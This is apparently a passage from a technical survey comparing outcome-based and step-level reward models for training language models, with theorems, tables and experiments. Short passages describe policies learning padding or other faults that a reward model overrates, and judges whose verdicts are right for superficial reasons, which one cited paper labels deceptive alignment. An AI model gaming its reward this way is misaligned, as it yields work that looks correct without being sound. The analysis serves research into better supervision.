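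Let *J*(*π*) be the true expected total of a policy and *J*r̂(*π*) the total according to the estimated rewards. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every policy satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of rollouts, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and the symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. The true reward function must be among the candidates. To get the error down to *ε*, the learner needs about *H*³*C*sa log(|ℛ|/*δ*)/*ε*² rollouts.

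The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. An estimate that is too high early in a rollout and too low later still fits the total. But suppose many rollouts pass through the same state. Given that state, what happened before it is independent of what happens after it, so if the error in either part varied between rollouts, the error in the total would vary too, and the estimate would not fit the totals well. Only a constant shift can remain, such as adding 0.1 to every first-step reward and subtracting 0.1 from every second-step reward, which changes no policy's total. States where the errors do vary must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most *C*sa times as often as the old one did.

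Under these coverage assumptions, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in *H*. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two in experiments probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

The same paper examines step rewards derived from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. A step's Q-value is the value just after the step, and its advantage is the Q-value minus the value before the step.

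Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy *μ* is a sound step reward. The expected sum of these advantages under a policy *π* equals *J*(*π*) − *J*(*μ*), where *J* is a policy's expected true reward. Since *J*(*μ*) is constant, the policy with the highest expected sum of advantages also has the highest expected true reward.

Q-values have no such guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, the learner first chooses left or right, which earns nothing, and then makes a second choice. The second choice earns 1 or 0 after going left and 2/3 or 1/2 after going right. The policy *μ* that supplies the estimates goes left and always makes the worse second choice, so the Q-value is 0 for going left and 1/2 for going right. The table shows the result for each direction when the learner makes the better second choice.

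| First choice | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses a third of the available reward. The sum counts the reward expected from going right at the first step, then counts the reward again at the second. If rollouts can vary in length, maximising the sum also encourages padding. An extra line that leaves the chance of success at 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum, although its advantage is zero.

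*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition. Step rewards preserve the best behaviour if every action with the highest cumulative step reward also leads to the best expected outcome. The guarantee fails if a worse action ties for the highest cumulative step reward.

A sound step reward can still be very hard to estimate. In the tree, if *μ* chooses at random, the correct first choice raises the chance of success from about one in a million to two in a million. Measuring that difference would take millions of continuations, about as many as finding the answer by luck.

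### Applying the guarantee to text

A language model's state is the entire text so far, so the last state and the last token together make up the complete rollout. State-action coverage at the last step is therefore the same as trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss token-level training with DPO. In the receipt analogy, two items now count as the same only if everything bought before them is also the same, so the same item rarely appears on two receipts.

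In the tree, with a random starting policy, both measures are about a million. The usual guarantees for step rewards also depend on *C*sa, so here the theorem equates two very weak guarantees. Step labels would not help much in a fixed batch of random rollouts either. Of 1,000 rollouts, only about one makes the first ten choices correctly, so the batch contains almost no information about the correct path beyond that point. Liu and colleagues found a large gap for the tree because their policy can use what it has learned to generate better rollouts.

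Coverage is much better when the model already succeeds some of the time. Suppose the new policy is the current one with its wrong rollouts removed. If the current policy solves the kennel problem 40% of the time, each correct rollout becomes 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as likely, and both coverage measures are 2.5. The theorem can therefore apply when training makes existing successes more frequent, but it is much less useful for a solution that the current policy would write once in a billion attempts.

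The bound is loose even with good coverage. For the policy that is right 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, the coverage of the correct path is 1/0.12, or about 8. With one candidate reward function for each path, an error of 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives about 110 million rollouts, before the unstated constant, even though the tree has only about a million different paths.

Treating different wordings of the same reasoning as one state could improve coverage. But *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) starts from such abstract states and still finds that the final outcome carries little signal about much earlier steps. Different states often lead to similar next states, so each stage makes it harder to tell a good earlier step from a bad one. If each stage preserves a fraction *η* of the signal, the final outcome contains only about *η*ᵏ of the signal from a step *k* stages earlier.

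Emadi's example is a factory process with *η* = 0.85, an initial signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 test items. The final inspection can then be used to judge steps up to about 47 stages before the end. By the same formula, ten times as much data would extend this by only about 14 stages. Emadi places this setting outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage worsens exponentially with the number of steps.

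The result is a bigger problem for judging whether the early steps were valid than for getting a correct final answer. A step that leaves little trace in the outcome also has little effect on it, at least while the policy continues as it does now.

### Where outcomes cost more

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how many more rollouts are needed when only total rewards are observed. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each rollout has a noisy label that equals the total on average. Their algorithm needs on the order of *H*⁴*C*sa/*ε*² rollouts, and they prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of *H*⁴/*ε*², even with good coverage. The corresponding lower bound when step rewards are observed is *H*³/*ε*².

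A rough calculation explains the fourth power. To lose at most *ε* overall, the learner must detect differences of about *ε*/*H* at each step, but the noise in the total can be proportional to *H*. The ratio of noise to signal is then *H*²/*ε*, and the number of samples needed grows with its square, *H*⁴/*ε*².

The extra factor of *H* is polynomial but can be large. It is 20 for a solution with 20 steps and 23,000 if every token of a long reasoning trace counts as a step. However, the result depends on the noise. In the hard case, each step has one state and two actions, so a learner given exact totals could solve for the rewards from little more than *H* suitably varied rollouts. An answer checker gives the same text the same label every time, so the bound may overstate the disadvantage of learning from its labels.

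Learning can become much harder if the label records only whether *every* step succeeded. A combination lock with *H* two-way switches works this way, since a failed attempt doesn't show which switches were wrong or how many. If each switch gave its own feedback, one attempt would be enough to work out the whole combination. Ren and Xie prove that for objectives of this kind a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ rollouts, even if *C*sa is at most 2. With 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 rollouts to bring the expected loss below 1/8.

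These results apply to fixed data, whereas *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner choose its next rollouts. The paper measures difficulty by coverability, the best coverage that any one set of data could provide for all the policies being considered. When coverability is good, its algorithm needs a number of rollouts proportional to *H*³/*ε*² to learn from outcomes, which is within about a factor of *H* of what a comparable algorithm needs when it observes step rewards.

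But they also construct a family of problems with only two steps where the gap is exponential. The rewards depend on *d* unknown numbers. About *d*²/*ε*² rollouts are enough with step rewards, but the number needed with outcomes alone grows exponentially with *d*. Each step's reward is informative, but their sum hides the information the learner needs. Learning from outcomes alone can therefore be hard even when rollouts are short.

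Chen and colleagues also found that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail in the worst case, no matter how much data is collected. An inaccurate model can keep the learner away from the rollouts that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the values together.

The gap between outcome and step labels may be smaller for learning to judge solutions than for learning to write them. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a verifier for *n*-step solutions needs on the order of *n*/ln *n* times as many labelled examples when it learns from outcomes instead of steps. For 20 steps, the ratio is about 6.7, which agrees with the paper's own measurement. The result depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy. Where nobody can confirm that condition, the paper treats the two kinds of label as equally efficient.

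### Sums, products and repaired errors

Whether the optimistic or the pessimistic theorems are more relevant depends partly on what a final-answer reward measures. Ren and Xie compare reward modelling for mathematics to the objective in which all steps must be correct. Emadi illustrates how much this objective differs from a sum over steps with a 100-step process that is 99% accurate at each step. It gets 99 steps right on average, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time.

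A final-answer reward doesn't exactly fit either description. It differs from a sum of correct steps because a solution with three correct lines and one fatal mistake gets no reward. It also differs somewhat from a product, because a wrong step doesn't always reduce the reward to zero. The classroom solution with its 3 boys got the full reward despite several false lines, and a reasoning model can go back and repair a mistake.

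Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time at each of 20 steps and later repairs half of its mistakes. Each step then has a 95% chance of doing no lasting damage, and the success rate rises from 12% to 36%. If the policy repairs nine mistakes in ten, the success rate is 82%. In this simple model, the success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly, because each step's chance of doing no lasting damage is closer to one. A policy that repairs its mistakes can therefore work through longer problems before rewards become too rare to learn from.

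Any final reward can be written as a sum, with zero at every step except the last, but this doesn't make the combination lock easier to learn. The last step's reward depends on all the earlier settings, so the state must include them, which makes coverage exponentially poor. Leaving them out gives good coverage, but the reward is then a product. Arithmetic can be easier because once a solution to the kennel problem has reached "21 kg a day", the remaining steps don't depend on how it got there, and many differently worded rollouts share that intermediate result.

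The link between steps and outcomes also determines what a verifier learns. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers verifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict and are rewarded only for a correct verdict. It proves that the written reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct if the verdicts are accurate, step correctness largely determines the outcome, and the verifier cannot predict the outcome before it starts to reason. If superficial features of a solution reveal whether it is right, the reasoning need not contain anything about the steps. Repaired errors and lucky answers also weaken the result, because they loosen the link between steps and outcome.

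### A small transformer that learns to take steps

The theorems so far concern how many samples learning needs, and they leave open whether ordinary training would find a good policy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the training process for a very small transformer (transformers are the type of network behind language models).

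The task uses two separate chains of numbers, such as 3→8→1→6 and 5→2→7→4. The prompt lists all the links in jumbled order, followed by a starting number, and the model must name the last number in the chain that contains it. If the starting number is 8, the answer is 6. A rollout stops as soon as the model writes the last number of either chain, and the model earns a reward of 1 if that number is correct.

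Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every version of this task in a single step. A single layer is enough if the model can write intermediate steps. It could follow the links forwards, or wander back and forth along the right chain for a very long time before reaching the end. Both strategies can earn almost the full reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

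Training still selects the direct route if the problems include enough easy cases, which start within a fixed distance of the end. Let *c* be the share of easy cases and *n* the length of each chain. After a training time of order *n*²/(*cε*²), the model takes a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − *ε*, even from starting points further from the end than any in training. If every training problem instead requires crossing at least a fixed fraction of the chain, the model remains almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

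This failure has a different cause from the one in the tree, where nearly every reward is zero. Here about half the rollouts succeed by chance. Before training, the model sometimes jumps to an unrelated number, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. If it jumps at 10% of its steps, a rollout that starts 50 steps from the end has a 0.5% chance of making 50 moves without a jump, so the first step has almost no effect on the reward. From five steps away, the chance of avoiding a jump is 59%, so correct steps noticeably affect the reward. What the model learns on short stretches also works on long ones, because each forward step is the same operation.

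The proof greatly simplifies training. The transformer has one layer with linear attention, only part of it is trainable, and it is trained with exact average gradients, with no sampling noise. It must also start with a slight preference for moving forwards, which stands in for pretraining. The training problems must all be either easy or hard, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is an artefact of their method. In small experiments, the main results held when they relaxed most of the simplifications.

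They also tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with three billion parameters. Each problem defined variables through arithmetic equations, and the model had to find the value of one of them. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. A second experiment used a smaller Qwen-style model that they had pretrained on worked solutions to simpler versions of the same task. In both experiments, the test contained only problems of the highest complexity, which was 15 for the first model and 20 for the second.

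| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Model pretrained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the highest complexity | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| All levels up to the highest | 96.2% | 84.77% |
| Easier levels only (up to 10 or 17) | 91.6% | 78.68% |

The third row is the most striking because these models never trained on problems as hard as those in the test. Easy problems still helped in a further experiment that held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget, so variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. But training only on very easy problems also failed. The results agree with the theory about which training sets work better, but whether 52.9% counts as the failure described in the theorem depends on how well the model did before training.

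For a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the efficient procedure, as classified by a language model. Favouring one correct method can also be a disadvantage. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse a model that looks for paths through a network of nodes. They prove that policy-gradient training drives the probability of wrong paths on the training problems towards zero. The variety of correct paths also falls, and continues to fall after accuracy reaches 100%. A KL penalty preserves some of the variety but can reduce accuracy.

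Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of policy-gradient training over imitating a fixed dataset mainly to exploration, because the improving policy finds correct paths that the dataset lacked. Easy problems help for a similar reason in the chain task. They provide successes that depend on the steps, and learning from these makes harder problems solvable.

### From theorems to trained models

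A lower bound proves that any learner that starts without knowing which problem in a family it faces will fail on at least one of them. This refutes the claim that outcome labels always suffice, but a pretrained model starts with a lot of knowledge, and the problems people give it are not the worst possible ones. An upper bound refutes the claim that learning from outcomes always takes exponentially more data. Researchers can't predict from either kind of bound how large the gap between outcome and step supervision will be for a particular model, so they have to measure it.

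The algorithms in the positive results also differ from those developers use. The least-squares method needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and the online algorithm of Chen and colleagues requires an optimisation that they describe as computationally inefficient. GRPO has neither requirement. The analysis by Ran-Milo and colleagues is closer to actual training, but it uses exact gradients and so leaves out the sampling noise that makes long rollouts hard to learn from.

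The theory's most important omission is probably generalisation between similar texts. When the state is the full text, two solutions that differ by one early word never share a state again, and the coverage measures treat everything after that word as unrelated. A trained network usually responds to both similarly, so rewarding one solution also changes the probability of the other. This could make outcome supervision far more efficient than the bounds suggest, but it could also spread faulty reasoning from a solution that reached the right answer by luck to many others. None of the theorems here determines which effect is larger.

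## Ranking experiments: outcome reward models against step-level models and voting

A ranking experiment compares reward models by having them choose from the same solutions. Researchers freeze a generator, sample many solutions to each test problem, have each reward model pick one per problem, and count how many picks have a correct final answer. Majority voting is a baseline because it needs no reward model, and pass@N is the ceiling. Because the generator is frozen, the count measures how well a reward model selects solutions, not what a policy would learn from its scores.

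### The large comparison of 2023

Lightman and colleagues ran the best-known ranking experiment. Their generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH test set. The ORM scored each solution by its prediction after the last token, and the PRM by the product of its predicted probabilities that each step was correct. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM is 29 problems. The ORM's lead over voting is only 14, so it may be partly due to which 500 problems were in the test.

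The PRM performed best at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. A larger pool contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that look convincing, and the PRM apparently ranked these first less often. Combining its scores with voting did not noticeably improve the results.

This comparison cannot show how much of the lead came from the step labels, because the two models learned from different solutions. The PRM's training set, PRM800K, was chosen to include many convincing wrong solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, did not overlap with PRM800K, and was about ten times as large. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have given it mostly wrong answers, and training it on a mix of PRM800K and random solutions did not improve its performance. Lightman and colleagues therefore compared their best attempt at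 each approach.

### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

To isolate the effect of the labels, they repeated the comparison with smaller models. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three series of reward models on identical solutions. The large PRM took the place of human labellers:

| Label | Source | What it records |
|---|---|---|
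| Step labels | Large PRM | Which steps are correct, up to the first mistake |
| Judged outcome | Large PRM | Whether the whole solution is correct |
| Matched outcome | Answer checker | Whether the final answer is correct |

Each reward model then chose among 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every training-set size, and models trained on judged outcomes clearly outperformed those trained on matched outcomes.

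The gap between the two outcome labels comes from false positives, solutions that an answer checker marks as correct despite errors in their reasoning. An ORM trained on those labels learns to accept faulty reasoning that the large PRM can mark as incorrect. Mislabelled examples therefore explain part of the ordinary ORM's disadvantage.

The gap between judged outcomes and step labels has a different cause. The step labels add only the position of the first mistake in a flawed solution, but this made a clear difference.

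Lightman and colleagues consider judged outcomes the more relevant baseline because they suspect that MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they invite readers to decide. For a developer who has an answer checker and no step labels, matched outcomes are the realistic choice, since the large PRM could be built only because people had already labelled steps. The labeller was also a step-level model, which may be easier for a small PRM to imitate than for an ORM, and the researchers could not afford to remove this weakness.

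The results also help explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches on school arithmetic. In the small-scale data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better once there were more of them.

### Fresh exam questions

The MATH problems had been online for years, so the generator might have seen some of them in pretraining. Lightman and colleagues therefore also used recent questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for college credit, and from the AMC mathematics competitions. The generator wrote 100 solutions per question.

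| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM's small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC. On the 150 AP questions, the ORM got about 107 right, against 116 for voting. Voting does badly when the generator's most common answer is wrong, as it often was on the AMC, while a scorer can still pick a less common answer that is correct. When the most common answer is usually right, a mediocre scorer lowers accuracy by picking other answers.

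### Fourteen subjects instead of one

Most later comparisons also used mathematics, where human step labels exist. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* tests whether the ranking holds in other domains. The researchers trained an ORM and a PRM that only output scores, and an ORM and a PRM that write a critique before scoring, all from the same starting models.

In mathematics they broadly reproduced the 2023 result. Among the models that only output scores, the PRM beat the ORM, and the smallest ORM did worse than voting. These ORMs even had cleaner outcome labels, because the researchers counted a training solution as correct only if human labellers had approved every step. Writing critiques improved both types and put the ORM slightly ahead of the PRM.

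The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question that covers 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. No human step labels exist for it, so the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model labelled the steps. The table shows each method's accuracy when choosing among 16 solutions from one of five generators.

| Generator | Voting | ORM, score only | PRM, score only | ORM with critique | PRM with critique | Pass@16 |
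|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The critique-writing ORM performed best with every generator. The two score-only models were never more than a point apart, and with the strongest generator they hardly improved on voting. However, the critique-writing ORM took about 0.057 seconds to score a solution, roughly a hundred times as long as a score-only model.

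The PRMs may have performed poorly partly because their step labels were machine-made. When the researchers randomly flipped step labels in the mathematics data, the score-only PRM became much worse. But better labels helped little on MMLU-Pro, where relabelling about 60% of the steps with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised accuracy by 1.0 point for the score-only PRM and 0.6 points for the critique-writing one.

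The critique-writing PRM was also handicapped by its training data, which included a critique only if its verdicts on the individual steps agreed with the step labels. Only 28% of the solutions passed this filter, compared with 51% for the ORM, and long solutions rarely did. A looser filter removed about a third of the resulting mismatch in length but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Neither this handicap nor the first accounts for most of the gap.

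In mathematics, step labels remain useful, and combining them with outcome labels can improve accuracy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports best-of-N accuracy on 500 MATH problems, averaged over six generators and pools of 8 to 128 solutions. Adding outcome labels to an existing step-level model raised its average from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the paper's own method of combining the two kinds of label reached 74.4%.

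### How errors in step scores add up

A PRM has to judge every step, so it has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. Suppose a PRM gives a very low score to 2% of sound steps, independently of each other. It will reject about 10% of sound five-step solutions and 64% of sound fifty-step solutions, whether the solution's score is the product of the step scores or the lowest of them.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* turns this idea into a theorem about products. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the logarithm of a PRM's score, Δ, is the sum of the errors at each of *T* steps. If the errors have an average variance of at least *σ*² and only steps up to *k* apart influence each other, then

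$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

where *ρ* limits how far nearby errors can cancel. The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided *σ*² is larger than 2*kρ*.

The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives a bound that does not depend on length, mainly because it assumes that the variance of the ORM's error is bounded at any length. A real ORM may also be less accurate on long solutions. The theorem for PRMs applies to products of step scores, while the experiments mostly used the lowest step score. That theorem also assumes that a correct final step means every earlier step was correct, which excludes solutions that repair a mistake.

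The measurements partly support the theory. On MMLU-Pro, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at recognising correct answers as the number of steps grew. Across the 14 subjects, the critique-writing PRM's gain over voting was smaller where solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.61), but the score-only PRM's gain had almost no correlation with length (−0.06).

PRMs can also score steps too highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious mistake. Correct steps therefore outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, and a PRM trained on this data tends to reward fluent, plausible steps, even in solutions that fail.

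### Long traces that contain self-correction

Reasoning models often backtrack after making a mistake. PRMs usually learn from labels that stop at the first mistake, which assumes that nothing after it can be right. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but end in the correct answer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* reports that PRMs did particularly badly at recognising these answers as correct. Larger ORMs did better than smaller ones, while larger PRMs did worse, perhaps because they fit the assumption in their training labels more closely.

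The ORMs used the reasoning in the solutions rather than simply recognising familiar answers. Their performance fell substantially when the researchers replaced all the steps except the last with steps from other solutions.

But the test doesn't distinguish solutions that correct their own errors from those that reach the right answer by luck. A PRM is wrong to reject a solution that corrects its error. When the error remains and the answer is right anyway, as in the classroom problem, the PRM is correct to reject the reasoning and loses the point only because the test counts final answers.

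Self-correction also spoils step labels made from continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. When *Athena* (2025) used a reasoning model to finish the solutions, the model recovered from so many mistakes that more than 98% of the steps counted as correct. Such labels contain hardly any information about which steps are wrong.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, used a 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among 8 to 64 attempts by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, at competition problems. They report that existing PRMs helped these models little or not at all and often did worse than voting. Letting each model score its own attempts worked better, with an advantage over separate PRMs of 3.3% or more according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

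On difficult problems, though, fewer than 10% of the solutions that the models approved were correct, partly because correct solutions were rare. If 2% of attempts are correct and a model approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, only about 8% of the solutions it approves will be correct.

These experiments offer evidence on what outcome training can teach a model about judging solutions, although they did not compare an ORM with a PRM. Without training on step labels, QwQ-32B scored 83.7 and DeepSeek-R1 83.5 at locating first mistakes in ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM. Feng and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and found that it got better at locating mistakes as its accuracy rose. The reasoning models had a computational advantage because they could write out an analysis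 before judging, while the PRM only output scores.

### Software agents

Developers often rank software agents' attempts with ORMs because test results label the outcome of a whole rollout, while a step such as opening a file or running a search is neither right nor wrong in itself. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), the ORM takes the bug report, the agent's actions and the resulting code changes as input. Sampling more attempts and using the ORM to select one improved the results, but they stayed below pass@k, so the agent often wrote a working repair that was not selected. This improvement, like the one Shum and colleagues reported a year later, shows that outcome labels can train a useful ranker even for very long rollouts. Neither result shows whether a step-level model would have done better.

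### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can pick the right response without identifying what makes it better. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) measures how often this happens in models that judge which of two responses people prefer. These models write reasons before the verdict, as critique-writing ORMs do, but they compare chat responses, code and other text instead of grading solutions.

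The researchers took human preference judgements with written explanations and had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate, concrete points. A judge had to list its five main reasons. Another model matched these with the human points, with each reason counting for at most one point. The judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human points that it found.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second response because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, although the second omitted one required idea. OpenAI's o3 found three of these four faults. The smaller o3-mini reached the same verdict but found none of them. Its reasons included the second response's emoji and a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

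Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini agreed with human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. A judge gets no credit for identifying a real flaw that the human expert didn't mention, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were bad.

Training judge models on verdicts alone made their reasons worse. Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO, rewarding one version only for correct verdicts and multiplying the other's verdict reward by a score for its reasons. With the verdict-only reward, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. The combined reward also produced more accurate judges,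 raising a 14-billion-parameter model's average on two other benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the results can be explained without any intention to deceive. Superficial cues are often enough when there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares pairwise judging with solving 500 MATH problems. The models often combined a correct verdict with a flawed critique, but rarely combined a correct answer with invalid reasoning. Random guessing gets half of all pairwise verdicts right but almost never produces the answer to a mathematics problem. An ORM that answers "Yes" or "No" also has only two options, so its critiques may well have the same weakness, although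 neither study tested that.

### What a final-answer count measures

Ranking experiments, like outcome labels, check only the final answer. A reward model therefore gets full credit whether it picks a sound solution or a lucky one that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Suppose a pool contains one lucky solution and 15 with wrong answers. A PRM that correctly marks all 16 as flawed may still select a wrong answer, while an ORM that mistakenly ranks the lucky solution highest gets credit.

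In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. They trained PRMs on different step labels, then tested how well each located the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions and how well it chose among eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | Locating mistakes (F1) |
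|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. The PRM trained on human labels was much better at finding mistakes, but the small differences in best-of-8 accuracy don't show this. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in many existing PRMs, the lowest score in a solution often falls on the step that states the final answer, so these models work largely as outcome judges even though they are trained on steps.

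None of the three models matched majority voting, which reached 66.2%, although the one in the last row was trained on PRM800K, the same labels used to train a model that beat voting by 8.6 points in 2023. The newer experiment used a different generator, a smaller pool and different problems. A ranking result is therefore specific to the generator, pool size and test set used, and a PRM trained on one generator's mistakes may miss another's.

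Scoring only final answers affects the two main results differently. Lightman and colleagues found that step labels helped even though the test gave no credit for sound reasoning, so the scoring is unlikely to explain their result. The ORMs' success on MMLU-Pro is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time and nobody checked the chosen solutions for faulty steps. It is still good evidence that ORMs find correct answers, which is all that some users need. Finding correct answers is not enough for training, however. Shum and colleagues found that a verifier that ranks solutions well can still make reinforcement learning collapse.

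## Training experiments: the same model rewarded for answers or for steps

Training is a harder test of a reward model than ranking, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. As an invented example, suppose that one rollout in 1,000 pads its reasoning with repeated steps and that the reward model overrates padding. If each round of training multiplies the odds of padding by 1.5, about half of the rollouts contain padding after 17 rounds. A test on the original rollouts would hardly have detected the fault, because only 0.1% of them contained padding.

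Qwen's developers found this difference with their general reward models, which learn from preferences. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compares a 72-billion-parameter reward model with its competitors on several benchmarks, then warns that such benchmarks do not accurately predict how well a policy trained with the reward model will perform.

Researchers have to train one policy with each reward to find out which reward trains the better policy. Ideally, both policies would start from the same model and use the same problems and the same amount of computation. In practice, the two training runs usually differ in something besides the reward.

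### Three rewards on school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model with 7,118 training problems and 1,319 test problems from GSM8K. They started from either the pretrained model with five worked examples in its prompt or the same model fine-tuned on the human-written solutions to the training problems. They count this fine-tuning as process supervision because people supply every step. It requires hundreds of tokens of human text per problem, compared with one to four for a final answer.

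From these starting points they trained by expert iteration, with three filters for choosing what the policy should imitate:

- The final-answer filter kept solutions with the correct answer out of 96 per problem.
- The ORM filter kept the one solution out of 96 that an outcome reward model scored highest.
- The PRM filter worked one step at a time. The policy proposed 96 versions of the next step, the process reward model picked one, and the policy continued from there.

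Each run had five rounds, and the researchers kept the round with the lowest final-answer error on the test set, which makes all the reinforcement learning results look somewhat better than they are.

At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model selected the final answer. For each model, people then graded the steps of 200 solutions with correct final answers. The trace error rates in the table are averages over graders. The lower end of each range is the share of solutions in which both graders found an error, and the upper end is the share in which at least one did.

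| Start | Filter in training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Final answer | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | None | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions | Final answer | Majority | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Prompt | Final answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
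| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions | Final answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Prompt | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

### Similar answers, different reasoning

The first two rows show the study's best-known result. Training on final answers and imitating human solutions led to nearly the same final-answer error, 23.5% and 22.3%, a difference of about 16 test problems. But trace error was 19.8% for the model trained on final answers and 11.4% for the model that imitated human solutions. The model trained on final answers had the higher trace error whether one grader or two had to mark an error for it to count, although the ranges overlap so much that the size of the gap is uncertain.

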